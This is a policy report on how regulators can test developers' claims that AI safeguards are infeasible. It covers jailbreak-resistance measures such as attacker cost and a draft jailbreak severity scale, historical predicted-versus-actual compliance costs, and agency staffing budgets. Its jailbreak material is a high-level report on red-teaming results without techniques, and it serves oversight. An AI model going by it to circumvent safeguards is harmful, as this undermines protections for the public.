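| Testers find no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours | Fable 5 met this before release | Anthropic's account of tests by governments, private organisations and its own staff |
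| The safeguards block one known technique in 99% of attempts | Anthropic met this within 18 days, with more false positives | Anthropic's own figures |
| A reliable jailbreak costs an attacker at least $300 | Two of four leading models met this | Tests by the research organisation FAR.AI |
| The developer uses defences that its competitors already run | Achievable by definition for at least some developers | FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard |

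In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300.

The agency can adjust a threshold set in dollars, requiring $300 of resistance this year and $5,000 the next, without pretending that any safeguard is perfect. Given these results, the companies behind Grok and Gemini could hardly argue that no method exists for meeting a rule that demanded more than $300 of resistance, though they could argue that they needed time or that the safeguard would damage their products.

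FAR.AI's minimum standard goes further in this direction, because it consists entirely of defences that developers already use in their products. An agency that adopted it could easily show that the techniques exist. But the standard would require no new defences, and a smaller firm might still struggle to afford compliance.

The choice of how to measure performance loss can change the answer as much as the level does. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which Fable 5 scored 75.14% overall when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, the score dropped to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. A developer could quote the science result to show that its safeguards were ruinous, while an agency could quote the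 overall result to show that they had almost no effect. An agency should therefore ask which users bear the loss before it accepts an average.

### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a way to grade jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic proposes to add up scores on four measures:

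- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
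- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise the total gives a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the developer cannot fix the problem soon or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

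A regulator could use such a scale to write a requirement that developers can meet. One rule might require a developer to block any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher within a set number of days after learning of it. Another might require that independent testers find no such jailbreak in 1,000 hours. Minor jailbreaks would not put a developer in breach, as they would under a ban on all jailbreaks, so it would be much harder to argue that the standard would halt all new releases. Anthropic proposes to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

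The scale would have shown where the two sides disagreed in June, though it would not have settled the dispute. If Anthropic's comparisons with weaker models are right, Amazon's finding provided no capability gain and rates CJS-0. If the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, as officials said, it would have scored highly on capability gain and probably on breadth. The two sides could then have spent the first weekend testing capability gain.

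The moving baseline is a drawback for a regulator. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated serious. The same behaviour today would rate zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. That makes sense for a single old flaw, but it also means that when one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every competitor's models get lower severity ratings, although the public is no safer. An agency could limit this problem by fixing the list of comparison tools on a set date and deciding for itself when to update it.

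The draft also comes from companies that it would bind, and it covers only cyberattacks. Companies may now be moving towards a common method. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to grade ordinary software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An agency can borrow the vocabulary of an industry scale, but it should set the passing grade itself and have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

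### Questions to send a developer

A letter to a developer who calls a requirement infeasible could ask the following:

1. Which techniques and combinations have you tried or studied, and which have you not?
2. What level of protection do you say is out of reach? What is the highest level you have reached, and how did you measure it?
3. Which of your products does the objection cover? Would your answer differ for a hosted model and one whose weights you release?
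4. What are you comparing the result with? Please list the other models, tools or earlier versions, and the date of the comparison.
5. What would the technique cost, in which unit, and which users or requests did you include? At what cost would you withdraw the objection?
6. By what date could you meet the requirement, and what work remains before then?
7. Does the objection apply to every developer or only to firms of a certain size or kind? If a competitor already meets the requirement, what prevents you from doing the same?
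8. What test result would show that you are wrong?

The last question is useful even if the developer answers it badly. A developer with real evidence of a technical limit can usually describe an experiment that would have come out differently if the limit did not exist.

Some answers will still be impossible to test. The easiest to recognise set an absolute standard with words such as "perfect", "never" or "any jailbreak". No finite number of tests can show that a safeguard is perfect, so no test result can prove the developer wrong. The agency should first check whether its own draft uses such words. If it does, the objection is fair, and the agency should replace them with numbers.

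A missing baseline, the thing a safeguard is being compared with, is harder to notice. "The safeguard provides no meaningful benefit" could mean no benefit over other companies' models, over an internet search, or over the same model without the safeguard. In June 2026 Anthropic compared Fable 5's outputs with those of other public models, while officials were concerned with the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because they used different baselines, each side could find support for its position without answering the other.

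The remaining sign is a drawback described without a unit, as in "prohibitive", "unworkable" or "a serious burden on users". The agency can ask for the added computing cost per thousand requests, the share of a named user group's harmless requests that would be blocked, or the number of weeks a release would be delayed. If the developer says it has never measured any of these, the agency should record the objection as untested and arrange the measurement itself.

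## What past disputes show about predicted and actual costs

An agency without its own measurements can judge a company's cost estimate only by how accurate earlier estimates were. Economists compare the cost predicted before a rule takes effect (ex ante) with the cost measured afterwards (ex post). These comparisons support a sizeable discount to industry forecasts and a smaller one to agencies' own forecasts, but the errors vary too much for any fixed discount to be reliable for a single rule.

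Most of the evidence concerns American pollution and workplace rules. People who think industry always exaggerates costs tend to cite the same few disputes, including those over vinyl chloride, car exhaust and acid rain.

### Vinyl chloride

Factories make the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride, a gas. In 1974, after doctors linked the gas to a rare liver cancer in PVC workers, OSHA cut the permitted level in workplace air from 500 parts per million to 1. Companies called the limit infeasible and argued it threatened most of the industry's plants. *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*, a page on the Cry Wolf Project's advocacy site, which collects such warnings, includes the prediction that "a valuable industry may disappear".

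OSHA's technical consultant also thought the limit was infeasible. OSHA published no cost estimate, so the consultant's estimate of about $1 billion was the most credible one available. The agency set the limit anyway. Companies sued, but a federal appeals court ruled that OSHA could require controls not yet in commercial use if it had enough evidence, and that it had enough in this case.

*Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), the Office of Technology Assessment's study for Congress of eight workplace rules, found that the PVC industry complied fully within 18 months. Companies spent between $228 million and $278 million, about a quarter of the forecast. They relied mostly on ordinary engineering that OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating the process. OSHA had not foreseen a new "stripping" process,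 on the market within a year, that improved PVC production and reduced exposure. Costs rose and the industry lost some capacity, but both effects were modest.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) cites another comparison. OSHA's consultant had estimated that limits weaker than 1 part per million would cost around $100 million a year. Researchers at the Wharton School later estimated that the stricter limit of 1 part per million cost about $20 million a year.

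This is probably the clearest case of an infeasibility claim proving wrong, so it is a poor guide to how large such errors usually are. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it less useful for judging later rules, because agencies began publishing fuller analyses in the late 1970s and letting outsiders criticise them earlier. But the consultant's mistake shows that an agency can pay for outside advice and still receive the industry's view.

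### Car emissions

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year. The EPA could grant a one-year delay if, among other conditions, a manufacturer showed that the technology was not available and the National Academy of Sciences had not found that it was. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, International Harvester and Volvo applied for the delay. They doubted that catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust, would last the required 50,000 miles in mass-produced cars.

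The Academy reported in January 1972 that the technology was not yet available. It thought the larger companies might still meet the limits if drivers could replace worn catalysts and buy petrol with very little lead. In May, the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused the delay. The agency's evidence came largely from the companies' test cars. Few of these had stayed within the limits over long distances, so EPA staff adjusted the results using assumptions about factors such as catalyst wear and the lead content of future petrol.

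In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had not shown this method to be reliable and sent the decision back. The judges also thought that wrongly refusing a one-year delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

Honda had meanwhile built an engine that needed no catalyst. It ignited a small amount of fuel-rich mixture in a side chamber, and the flame then ignited a mixture with much less fuel in the main cylinder. A Honda car with this engine met the 1975 limits in EPA tests, and in February 1973 the Academy described this type of engine as the most promising approach. Honda then converted a full-size Chevrolet Impala, which also met the limits in EPA tests. This answered a possible objection from American manufacturers that the engine had been shown to work only in small cars.

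A few successful test cars had shown that a method existed, but not that General Motors could redesign and retool its whole range in two years. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the delay and set weaker interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Manufacturers fitted catalysts to most American cars of the 1975 model year. After further postponements, the full limits took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide.

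The companies were wrong about whether the technology could work, but they may have been right about the date. This is hard to judge because each postponement reduced the pressure to finish the work.

### Acid rain

A 1990 law limited power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and let companies trade permits to emit the gas. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting emissions ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $75 a ton in 1997 and about $150 in early 1999.

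The famous tenfold or twentyfold gap comes from comparing the highest early industry figure with a market price. The economist Dallas Burtraw, whom Harrington and colleagues cite, thought the right comparison was between a forecast permit price of $250 and an actual price of about $125. A permit price also reflects the cost of the last ton that companies choose to cut, which can differ a lot from the average cost per ton.

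The forecast of total spending in the programme's first phase was about right. The consultancy ICF predicted in 1990 that companies would spend between $450 million and $860 million a year, and two later studies estimated the cost in 1995 at $726 million and $832 million. ICF predicted that the stricter second phase, which began in 2000, would cost $1.6 billion to $5.3 billion a year by 2010. Analysts had lowered this to between $1.0 billion and $1.8 billion by 1998, but those figures were still forecasts.

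Part of the saving came from equipment that performed better than expected. Scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, typically caught about 95% of it rather than the predicted 80% to 85%. Power companies also found that older boilers could burn a mixture with 40% low-sulphur coal, where analysts had assumed 5%. The rest of the saving came largely from changes unrelated to the rule. Railway deregulation made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western states. This and other outside changes eliminated about two million tons of emissions that forecasters had expected the rule to remove.

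There is also evidence that the programme cost more than it needed to. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, describes a 2002 study in which almost a quarter of the generating units were not using the cheapest way to comply. The researchers blamed political and institutional constraints in the states, and advised regulators to treat a model's cheapest solution as the lowest possible cost, not as the best estimate. An advocate can therefore choose a year and a benchmark to show that forecasts of this programme's costs were too high, too low or about right.

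### Counts across many rules

To find out which outcome is typical, researchers have collected as many comparisons of predicted and actual costs as they could. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts and found 25 rules for which an agency had estimated the cost and someone had later studied the result in reasonable detail. They called an estimate accurate if the later cost fell within the agency's stated range or, where the agency gave a single figure, within 25% of it.

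Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson found that agencies had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated that of 2 and estimated 5 accurately, while 6 cases were unclear. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, but in the results that is the number for unit costs, such as the cost per ton of pollution or per vehicle. The journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), expanded the sample to 28 rules and counted 14 overestimates and 3 underestimates of total cost.

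Later reviews found a similar pattern, though less consistently. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises a 2005 review by the White House's budget office, which could compare predicted and actual costs for 40 rules and took some of its cases from Harrington and colleagues. Morgenstern reports 34 comparisons from nine case studies, but only 12 concern costs, and the other 22 concern benefits or effectiveness.

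| Comparison | Estimate too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, total cost, 25 rules | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999, unit cost, 25 rules | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| White House budget office, 2005, as reported by Simpson, 40 rules | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Morgenstern, 12 cost comparisons | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The ten overestimates Morgenstern reports are not decisive, because nine of them come from only two sources. Five are efficiency standards for household appliances, all from one study, and four come from a single loan programme for sewage works in four states. Morgenstern sees only a slight tendency to overestimate costs, and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits.

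The 1999 sample has its own problems. Eight of its 25 rules used permit trading, fees or similar incentives, which are rare in regulation as a whole, and the agencies overestimated the costs of seven of them. One of the 12 overestimates of total cost is for the second phase of the acid rain programme, which had not yet produced an outcome. In four others, companies complied in ways that differed substantially from the agency's plans, so the lower cost did not achieve the expected result.

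Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of unit costs for EPA and OSHA rules were too low about as often as they were too high. An agency estimating the cost of a particular safeguard therefore has no general reason to lower its figure. Agencies may also have improved at estimating total costs. The estimates were too high for all five federal rules from before 1981. For later rules, five estimates were too high, four were accurate and two were too low.

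*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) instead examines why cost estimates turn out wrong, using 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. Only a few of the studies supported any conclusion about a rule's total cost, but for nearly 70% of the rules, companies had complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

### Industry's own forecasts

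Almost all of these counts cover agencies' estimates. Harrington and colleagues excluded industry's forecasts because companies have a motive to inflate them. There is less evidence on industry's forecasts, but it points more strongly to overestimation.

Simpson describes a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared forecasts of capital spending under five EPA rules with what companies actually spent. Industry's forecast was too high in four cases and the EPA's in three, and industry's overestimates were somewhat bigger. A later review of fuel and vehicle rules also found that the EPA's forecasts were closer to the actual price changes than industry's.

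In 1997, Hart Hodges compared forecast costs with later costs for 12 environmental and workplace rules. The forecast was higher in every case, and in 11 it was more than double the later cost. Harrington and colleagues object that some of these comparisons compare an early forecast with a later one instead of with the actual cost, and that the work does not properly account for what companies would have done without the rule.

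Industry expected the technology for California's 1990s low-emission car standard to add $788 to the cost of producing a car, while the state's regulator predicted $170 in 1990 and $114 in 1994. A 1998 survey found that the actual cost was $83, though the regulator ran the survey itself. By that measure, industry's estimate was more than nine times the actual cost, and the regulator's 1994 estimate was about 1.4 times.

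Companies do not always give the highest cost estimate. In the cotton dust case, the textile industry's estimate was about half that of OSHA's contractor. Some companies may gain from a rule, which gives them a reason to understate its cost. DuPont owned patents on several substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Harrington and colleagues suggest that it may have seen the end of CFCs as a chance to win customers.

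A company can overestimate the cost of a rule without lying. If it has to produce an estimate quickly, it will often quote the price of off-the-shelf equipment, since it has little reason to pay engineers to find a cheaper design for a rule that may never pass. Accusing such a company of bad faith won't improve the estimate, but an agency may get a better one by asking which alternatives the company has priced.

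Collections of failed warnings cannot show how often companies exaggerate. The Cry Wolf Project gathers predictions to make a case against industry, so it has no reason to look for those that came true. Its examples are useful for finding the original documents.

### Why estimates miss

When actual costs turn out lower than predicted, the usual explanation is new technology, and it is often correct. Agencies tend to base their estimates on existing equipment because they may have to defend the choice in court. When American officials first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, nobody could produce the refrigerant HFC-134a commercially. Within about five years, it was in most new car air conditioners.

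Sometimes the innovation is very simple. Harrington and colleagues mention a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle that officials thought would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took various precautions and had to destroy only three cows.

The Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA had usually been right about whether an industry could comply and often wrong about how. Its other cases show several ways for a cost estimate to go wrong:

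| Rule and industry | Predicted cost | Actual cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton dust, 1978, textile mills | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Foreign competition pushed mills to modernise, and the new machines made less dust |
| Lead, 1978, recycling smelters | $150 million in equipment | At most about $20 million by early 1994 | Smelters relied on respirators and hygiene, and lead in the air stayed above the limit |
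| Ethylene oxide, 1984, hospitals | $24 million a year | Somewhat more | Many hospitals went well below the limit, partly for fear of lawsuits |
| Formaldehyde, 1987, foundries | $11 million a year | $6 million a year | Most foundries switched to safer resins that were already on sale |

The cotton dust forecast was wrong partly because its baseline, the analyst's assumption about what would happen without the rule, left out many new machines that the mills would have bought anyway. OSHA's consultant on asbestos made a similar error by greatly overestimating workers' exposure, which roughly doubled the estimated cost of the 1972 limit.

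The lead smelters reported low costs, but most of them had not done what the rule required. The same thing happened with coke ovens in steelworks. OSHA's consultant expected three companies to spend about $91 million, but a survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, largely because they had not fully complied. Such cases are not proof that industry exaggerates the cost of compliance.

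An agency may also change a rule after estimating its cost. Agencies often propose a strict rule and relax it after hearing from industry. One study that Harrington and colleagues cite found cost-saving changes during the drafting of all 12 rules it examined. Some of these changes come days before publication, too late for the economists to revise their estimates. The final rule then costs less than forecast because it requires less, though the evidence that this happens often is anecdotal.

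Some agencies deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost. An EPA division that regulated industrial wastewater did so as standard practice, since a court or a hostile industry is more likely to attack an estimate for being too low. Public comment also tends to raise estimates, because companies complain loudly when an agency's figure is too low, while hardly anyone has a reason to report one that is too high.

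Cost estimates can also be too low because analysts leave out some costs or are too optimistic about a technology, as the EPA was when it set quotas for biofuels that the industry was slow to develop.

### Why an average ratio proves little

Many reviews divide each predicted cost by the actual cost and average the ratios. Simpson shows that an average above one does not imply that the forecasters were biased upwards.

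Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost can make forecasts look too high when they are too low. Suppose an agency predicts that a rule will cost 100, and the actual cost is equally likely to be 50 or 200. The average actual cost is 125, so the forecast is too low. But the ratio is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, and the average of 1.25 makes the forecast look 25% too high. This happens because the ratio can rise without limit when actual costs are low but can't fall below zero when they are high.

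In Simpson's example, the actual cost is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 is right on average, but the average ratio of predicted to actual cost is still 1⅓.

Counting overestimates also ignores how large the errors are. Suppose ten rules are each predicted to cost 100, and nine cost 80 while one costs 280. The forecaster was too high nine times out of ten, but the rules together cost 1,000, as predicted. Real costs could well follow this pattern, because a rule's total cost is often the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and occasionally both are large.

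Simpson then tested for bias by fitting a regression line to the pairs of predicted and actual costs. If the forecasts were unbiased, the line should have a slope of 1 and pass through zero. For 18 rules from the US, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, the slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, and the line passed close enough to zero that he could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased.

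This is weak evidence that agencies get costs right on average. The sample has only 18 rules, which Simpson chose because they had usable numbers, and a test on so few could easily miss a moderate bias. He makes only modest claims for the result. Individual predictions ranged from about one-fifth to 11 times the actual cost, and he concludes that the estimates may be more inaccurate than biased.

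The objection also has limits. Simpson left industry's forecasts out of his test, so it does not show that they were unbiased. And in the ten-rule example, an official guessing whether the next rule will cost less than predicted should still guess that it will, and would go wrong only by cutting the budget for all ten.

### How far this carries over to AI

The historical studies mostly cover direct spending on buying and operating equipment. Harrington and colleagues list other costs that agencies do not normally estimate, including disrupted production, distracted managers and slower innovation. For an AI safeguard, these indirect costs could exceed the direct ones. A classifier may cost little to run and still drive away customers whose harmless requests it blocks. The record therefore gives some reason to discount a developer's estimate of computing and engineering costs, but is of very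 little use in judging the developer's estimate of lost usefulness.

AI products also change much faster than smelters. The computing power needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell steeply within about a year, so an estimate that a developer made honestly may be out of date before a rule takes effect. That would justify discounting the estimate more heavily, but only if the rule allows time for the improvement. Harrington and colleagues point out that when companies win a delay and compliance turns out to be cheaper than forecast, the delay may be part of the reason. The original forecast might have been about right if the rule had applied at once. An agency that wants a safeguard in place within three months should not assume savings that took other industries years to find.

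Another difference puts the agency at a disadvantage. People who misuse AI models keep inventing new jailbreaks, whereas sulphur dioxide does not adapt to scrubbers. A developer may have to retrain a classifier repeatedly to maintain the same level of protection, so its costs could rise after the rule takes effect.

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so an agency can usually name every developer subject to a rule for those models. This avoids a common source of error, as when OSHA misjudged how many plants and workers its cotton dust rule would cover. Averages are less helpful with so few companies, since the outcome may depend on the finances of one or two. One company with a working system, as Honda had in 1973, can be more useful evidence than any count of old forecasts. The agency still has to ask whether that company's method would work in its rivals' products,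 and how soon.

Hardly anyone has measured what an AI safety rule cost after it took effect, because most such rules are too new. Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later study when the agency adopts the rule, because the necessary data are otherwise hard to recover. For a classifier requirement, the agency could record the developer's cost forecast and its own, then measure the added computing cost, the share of harmless requests blocked and any delay to releases. It should measure the protection achieved at the same time, or it may mistake poor compliance for a saving, as happened with the lead smelters.

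Until such records exist, an agency could treat a developer's figure for total cost as near the top of the plausible range and half of it as a middle guess. No study has derived that fraction. The discount is smaller than Hodges's results would suggest, because of the doubts about his sample, and it makes sense only where developers have a year or more and can choose their own method. For the unit cost of a specific technique already in use, the agency should start with no discount. In either case, it should allow for the chance that the real cost will exceed the developer's figure.

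Such a guess can show where evidence is needed, though it can't replace evidence in court. Suppose developers say that a safeguard will cost each of them $40 million a year. If they could all afford that, the agency doesn't need to dispute the figure. If they could afford $20 million but not $40 million, the decision depends on the true cost, and the agency should pay for its own estimate. If even $10 million would ruin several of them, the agency should probably redesign the rule before arguing about the number.

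## Building a technical team inside the agency

Once an agency has turned an objection into a testable claim, it needs people who can test it. It can hire some of them as contractors for a single dispute, but it needs its own staff to choose the contractors, notice a weak report and defend the result in court. In the vinyl chloride dispute, for example, OSHA's officials had to overrule their own consultant.

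### The skills a feasibility judgment needs

Suppose a developer says that a new classifier would add 40% to the cost of answering each request. Engineers who have trained large models and served them to customers can often tell whether the 40% comes from the technique itself or from a hurried first attempt at it. They would ask how big the classifier is, whether it screens every request or only suspicious ones, and how much of the time the chips sit idle. An official who has only read about classifiers would have no good basis for accepting or rejecting the figure.

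Security testers try to get past the safeguard. They need enough skill that their failure is evidence the safeguard is strong, because an expert may be able to break in an afternoon what beginners can't.

Testers without a scientific background may count any long, technical answer as a breach, or overlook a short one that solves the hardest step. The agency therefore needs subject specialists, such as a virologist who can judge whether an answer would help someone grow a virus or only repeats a textbook.

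Cost engineers use measurements to estimate what a safety technique would cost. They separate one-time costs, such as building a classifier, from the cost of each request, and they work out how both change for a smaller firm. Economists can then judge whether the companies could afford the total.

Lawyers should join the team at the start. If the legal test is based on the typical firm, a lawyer could stop the engineers from spending six months on the hardest case at the smallest company. Lawyers also have to decide how the agency can rely on a developer's trade secrets without publishing them.

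### Talking with experts and doing the work

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to contribute to a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently with its contributors without being able to contribute. Collins had spent years among physicists studying gravitational waves, though he could not have built a detector. In 2006 he answered technical questions about the subject, and physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not reliably tell which were Collins's.

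UK AISI hires both kinds of people. In August 2026 it advertised for a manager to run research programmes on cyberattacks and autonomous AI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, applicants had to understand the work well enough to challenge researchers and judge what was hard, speculative or stuck, but they did not have to be machine learning researchers themselves.

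Staff who can discuss the technical work fluently but can't do it themselves are still useful in a dispute over feasibility. They can restate the objection, notice that a developer has compared its safeguard with the wrong baseline, and choose a competent contractor. But the best answer to the claim that nobody can do something is a working example, and only people who can do the work can build one or check someone else's.

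The team's skill matters most when an attempt fails. If the agency's engineers cannot get a classifier to work, either the technique is infeasible or the engineers are not good enough, and the developer will prefer the first explanation. A failed attempt is useful evidence that a technique is infeasible only if the same people have succeeded at comparable tasks. An agency could check this by having its team first reproduce a safeguard that is known to work.

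Technical skills go out of date. An engineer who last trained a model three years ago may know less about today's methods than a good programme manager who talks to researchers every week. The agency can slow this by giving its engineers time for their own research, which also makes the jobs easier to fill.

AI agents can now do some of the programming, and UK AISI's job advertisement lists willingness to use them as an advantage. But the best agents come from the companies whose claims the agency is checking. An agency testing a claim by OpenAI should not rely on OpenAI's model alone to write the experiment and interpret the results. It could repeat the important steps with a rival's model or an open-weight one.

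### What the British, American and European bodies have

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has much more funding than its US counterpart, CAISI. AISI lists its funding as £66 million a year on its website, while Congress allots CAISI about $10 million, roughly one-eighth of the British budget according to ABC News.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Home | The Cabinet Office, under changes announced in July 2026 | The Commerce Department, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
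| Yearly budget | £66 million, before an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in the 2026 financial year |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Perhaps 22 to 33 people in all, estimated from the budget |
| Pay | £65,000 to £145,000 for most offers | About $195,200 at the top of the ordinary scale, with special authority to pay more |
| Computing power | Priority access to a public programme worth over £1.5 billion | No comparable programme; outside experts have urged the government to build a secure cluster |
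| Legal basis | A research body without regulatory powers | A unit that tests unreleased models by voluntary agreement |
| Public output | Still publishing evaluations of named models in autumn 2026 | Stopped publishing its model reviews in June 2026 |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the extra British money. The amount it adds to the yearly budget depends on how many years it has to cover. UK AISI can use only part of the £1.5 billion computing programme, which also serves other users.

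UK AISI can pay more than most of the civil service because it adds an allowance for technical skill. At the highest level, the allowance makes up £70,395 of the £145,000 salary. Leading developers can still pay far more, so the institute also offers early access to unreleased models and the freedom to publish.

UK AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of its former parent department, DSIT (2026). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Few other public bodies have as much practice at the work that feasibility tests require.

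But UK AISI cannot impose requirements. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the government replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Ministers gave a similar answer that October, also recorded on Parallel Parliament, describing the institute's task as scientific research. If a British regulator proposed a safeguard, UK AISI could tell it whether the technique worked, but the regulator would have to make and defend the rule.

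The EU AI Office has the opposite balance. The AI Act lets the European Commission, through the office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, including technology specialists, lawyers and economists. That target covered the whole office, which also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so the number who could build or break a safeguard is certainly much smaller. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel advises it. These experts can fill gaps, but the office's own staff still have to judge whether their findings are right.

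### What a technical team costs

The most detailed public costing is a May 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of what CAISI would need to carry out the government's AI Action Plan. It put the centre's existing funds at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

A limited centre would need $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations and write some standards, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The government requested a similar amount, $27 million, for the 2027 financial year. An equipped centre that could do everything in the plan would need $84 million.

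The $84 million includes four programmes:

| Programme | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Subtotal | $52.0 million |

Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing power make up the other $32 million.

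The main unit cost is about $350,000 a year per employee. The institute takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other running costs. It uses the same figure for everyone, though it acknowledges this is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. It then adds 10% for other overheads. Contracts and grants add 10% of the resulting base, and computing power adds 8%.

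At these rates, each employee costs about $454,000 in total (350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18). The $10 million to $15 million available to CAISI would support 22 to 33 people, and the $52 million for the four programmes would pay for about 149.

The Institute for Progress wants a bigger centre, and it consulted people at evaluation organisations, who tend to favour more spending on evaluation. Its staffing levels are still plausible compared with UK AISI's, which it used as a check. Its figures are more useful for estimating costs than for planning feasibility work, because the AI Action Plan mostly concerns what models can do, rather than whether developers can meet safety requirements.

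### A team devoted to feasibility

A small team might have eight engineers, five security testers, three cost engineers or economists, three subject specialists, two lawyers, and three managers and support staff. These 24 people could probably handle two or three disputes at a time. The numbers are a judgment, but the cost follows from the Institute for Progress's rates:

| Item | Computing at 8% | Larger computing budget |
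|---|---|---|
| 24 people at $350,000 | $8.4 million | $8.4 million |
| Other overheads | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Contracts and grants | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Computing power | $0.7 million | $5.0 million |
| Yearly total | $10.9 million | $15.2 million |

Even the cheaper version would cost slightly more than CAISSI's whole appropriation, so an agency in CAISSI's position could not set up such a team by reassigning a few staff. It would need new money, or it would have to give up most of its testing.

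The 8% share for computing power may be enough to test existing models, since attacking a hosted chatbot takes far less computing than training one. Data filtering is harder to check because the only direct test is to train one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text and then compare them.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, would need 6 × 7 billion × 500 billion = 2.1 × 10²² calculations. If a chip performs 300 trillion useful calculations a second, the run takes about 19,400 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, it costs about $58,000.

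A single run looks affordable but would prove very little. The agency would want an unfiltered model for comparison, several versions of the filter, and repeats to see how much the results vary by chance. Ten runs would cost $580,000 and leave about $160,000 of the computing budget for everything else that year.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $17.5 million on the same assumptions, or 24 times the small team's yearly computing budget. Even the $84 million centre would have only about $5.7 million for computing, a third of the cost of this run. The leading models cost far more to train.

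The 8% share therefore pays for experiments on small models but not for testing whether the results hold at larger sizes, and a developer's most likely objection is that they may not. With $5 million, the team could train three medium models of 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, at about $1.5 million a run, and look for a trend between the small and medium models. For anything bigger, it would have to borrow a national laboratory's computer or arrange an experiment on the developer's machines.

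### A more expensive estimate

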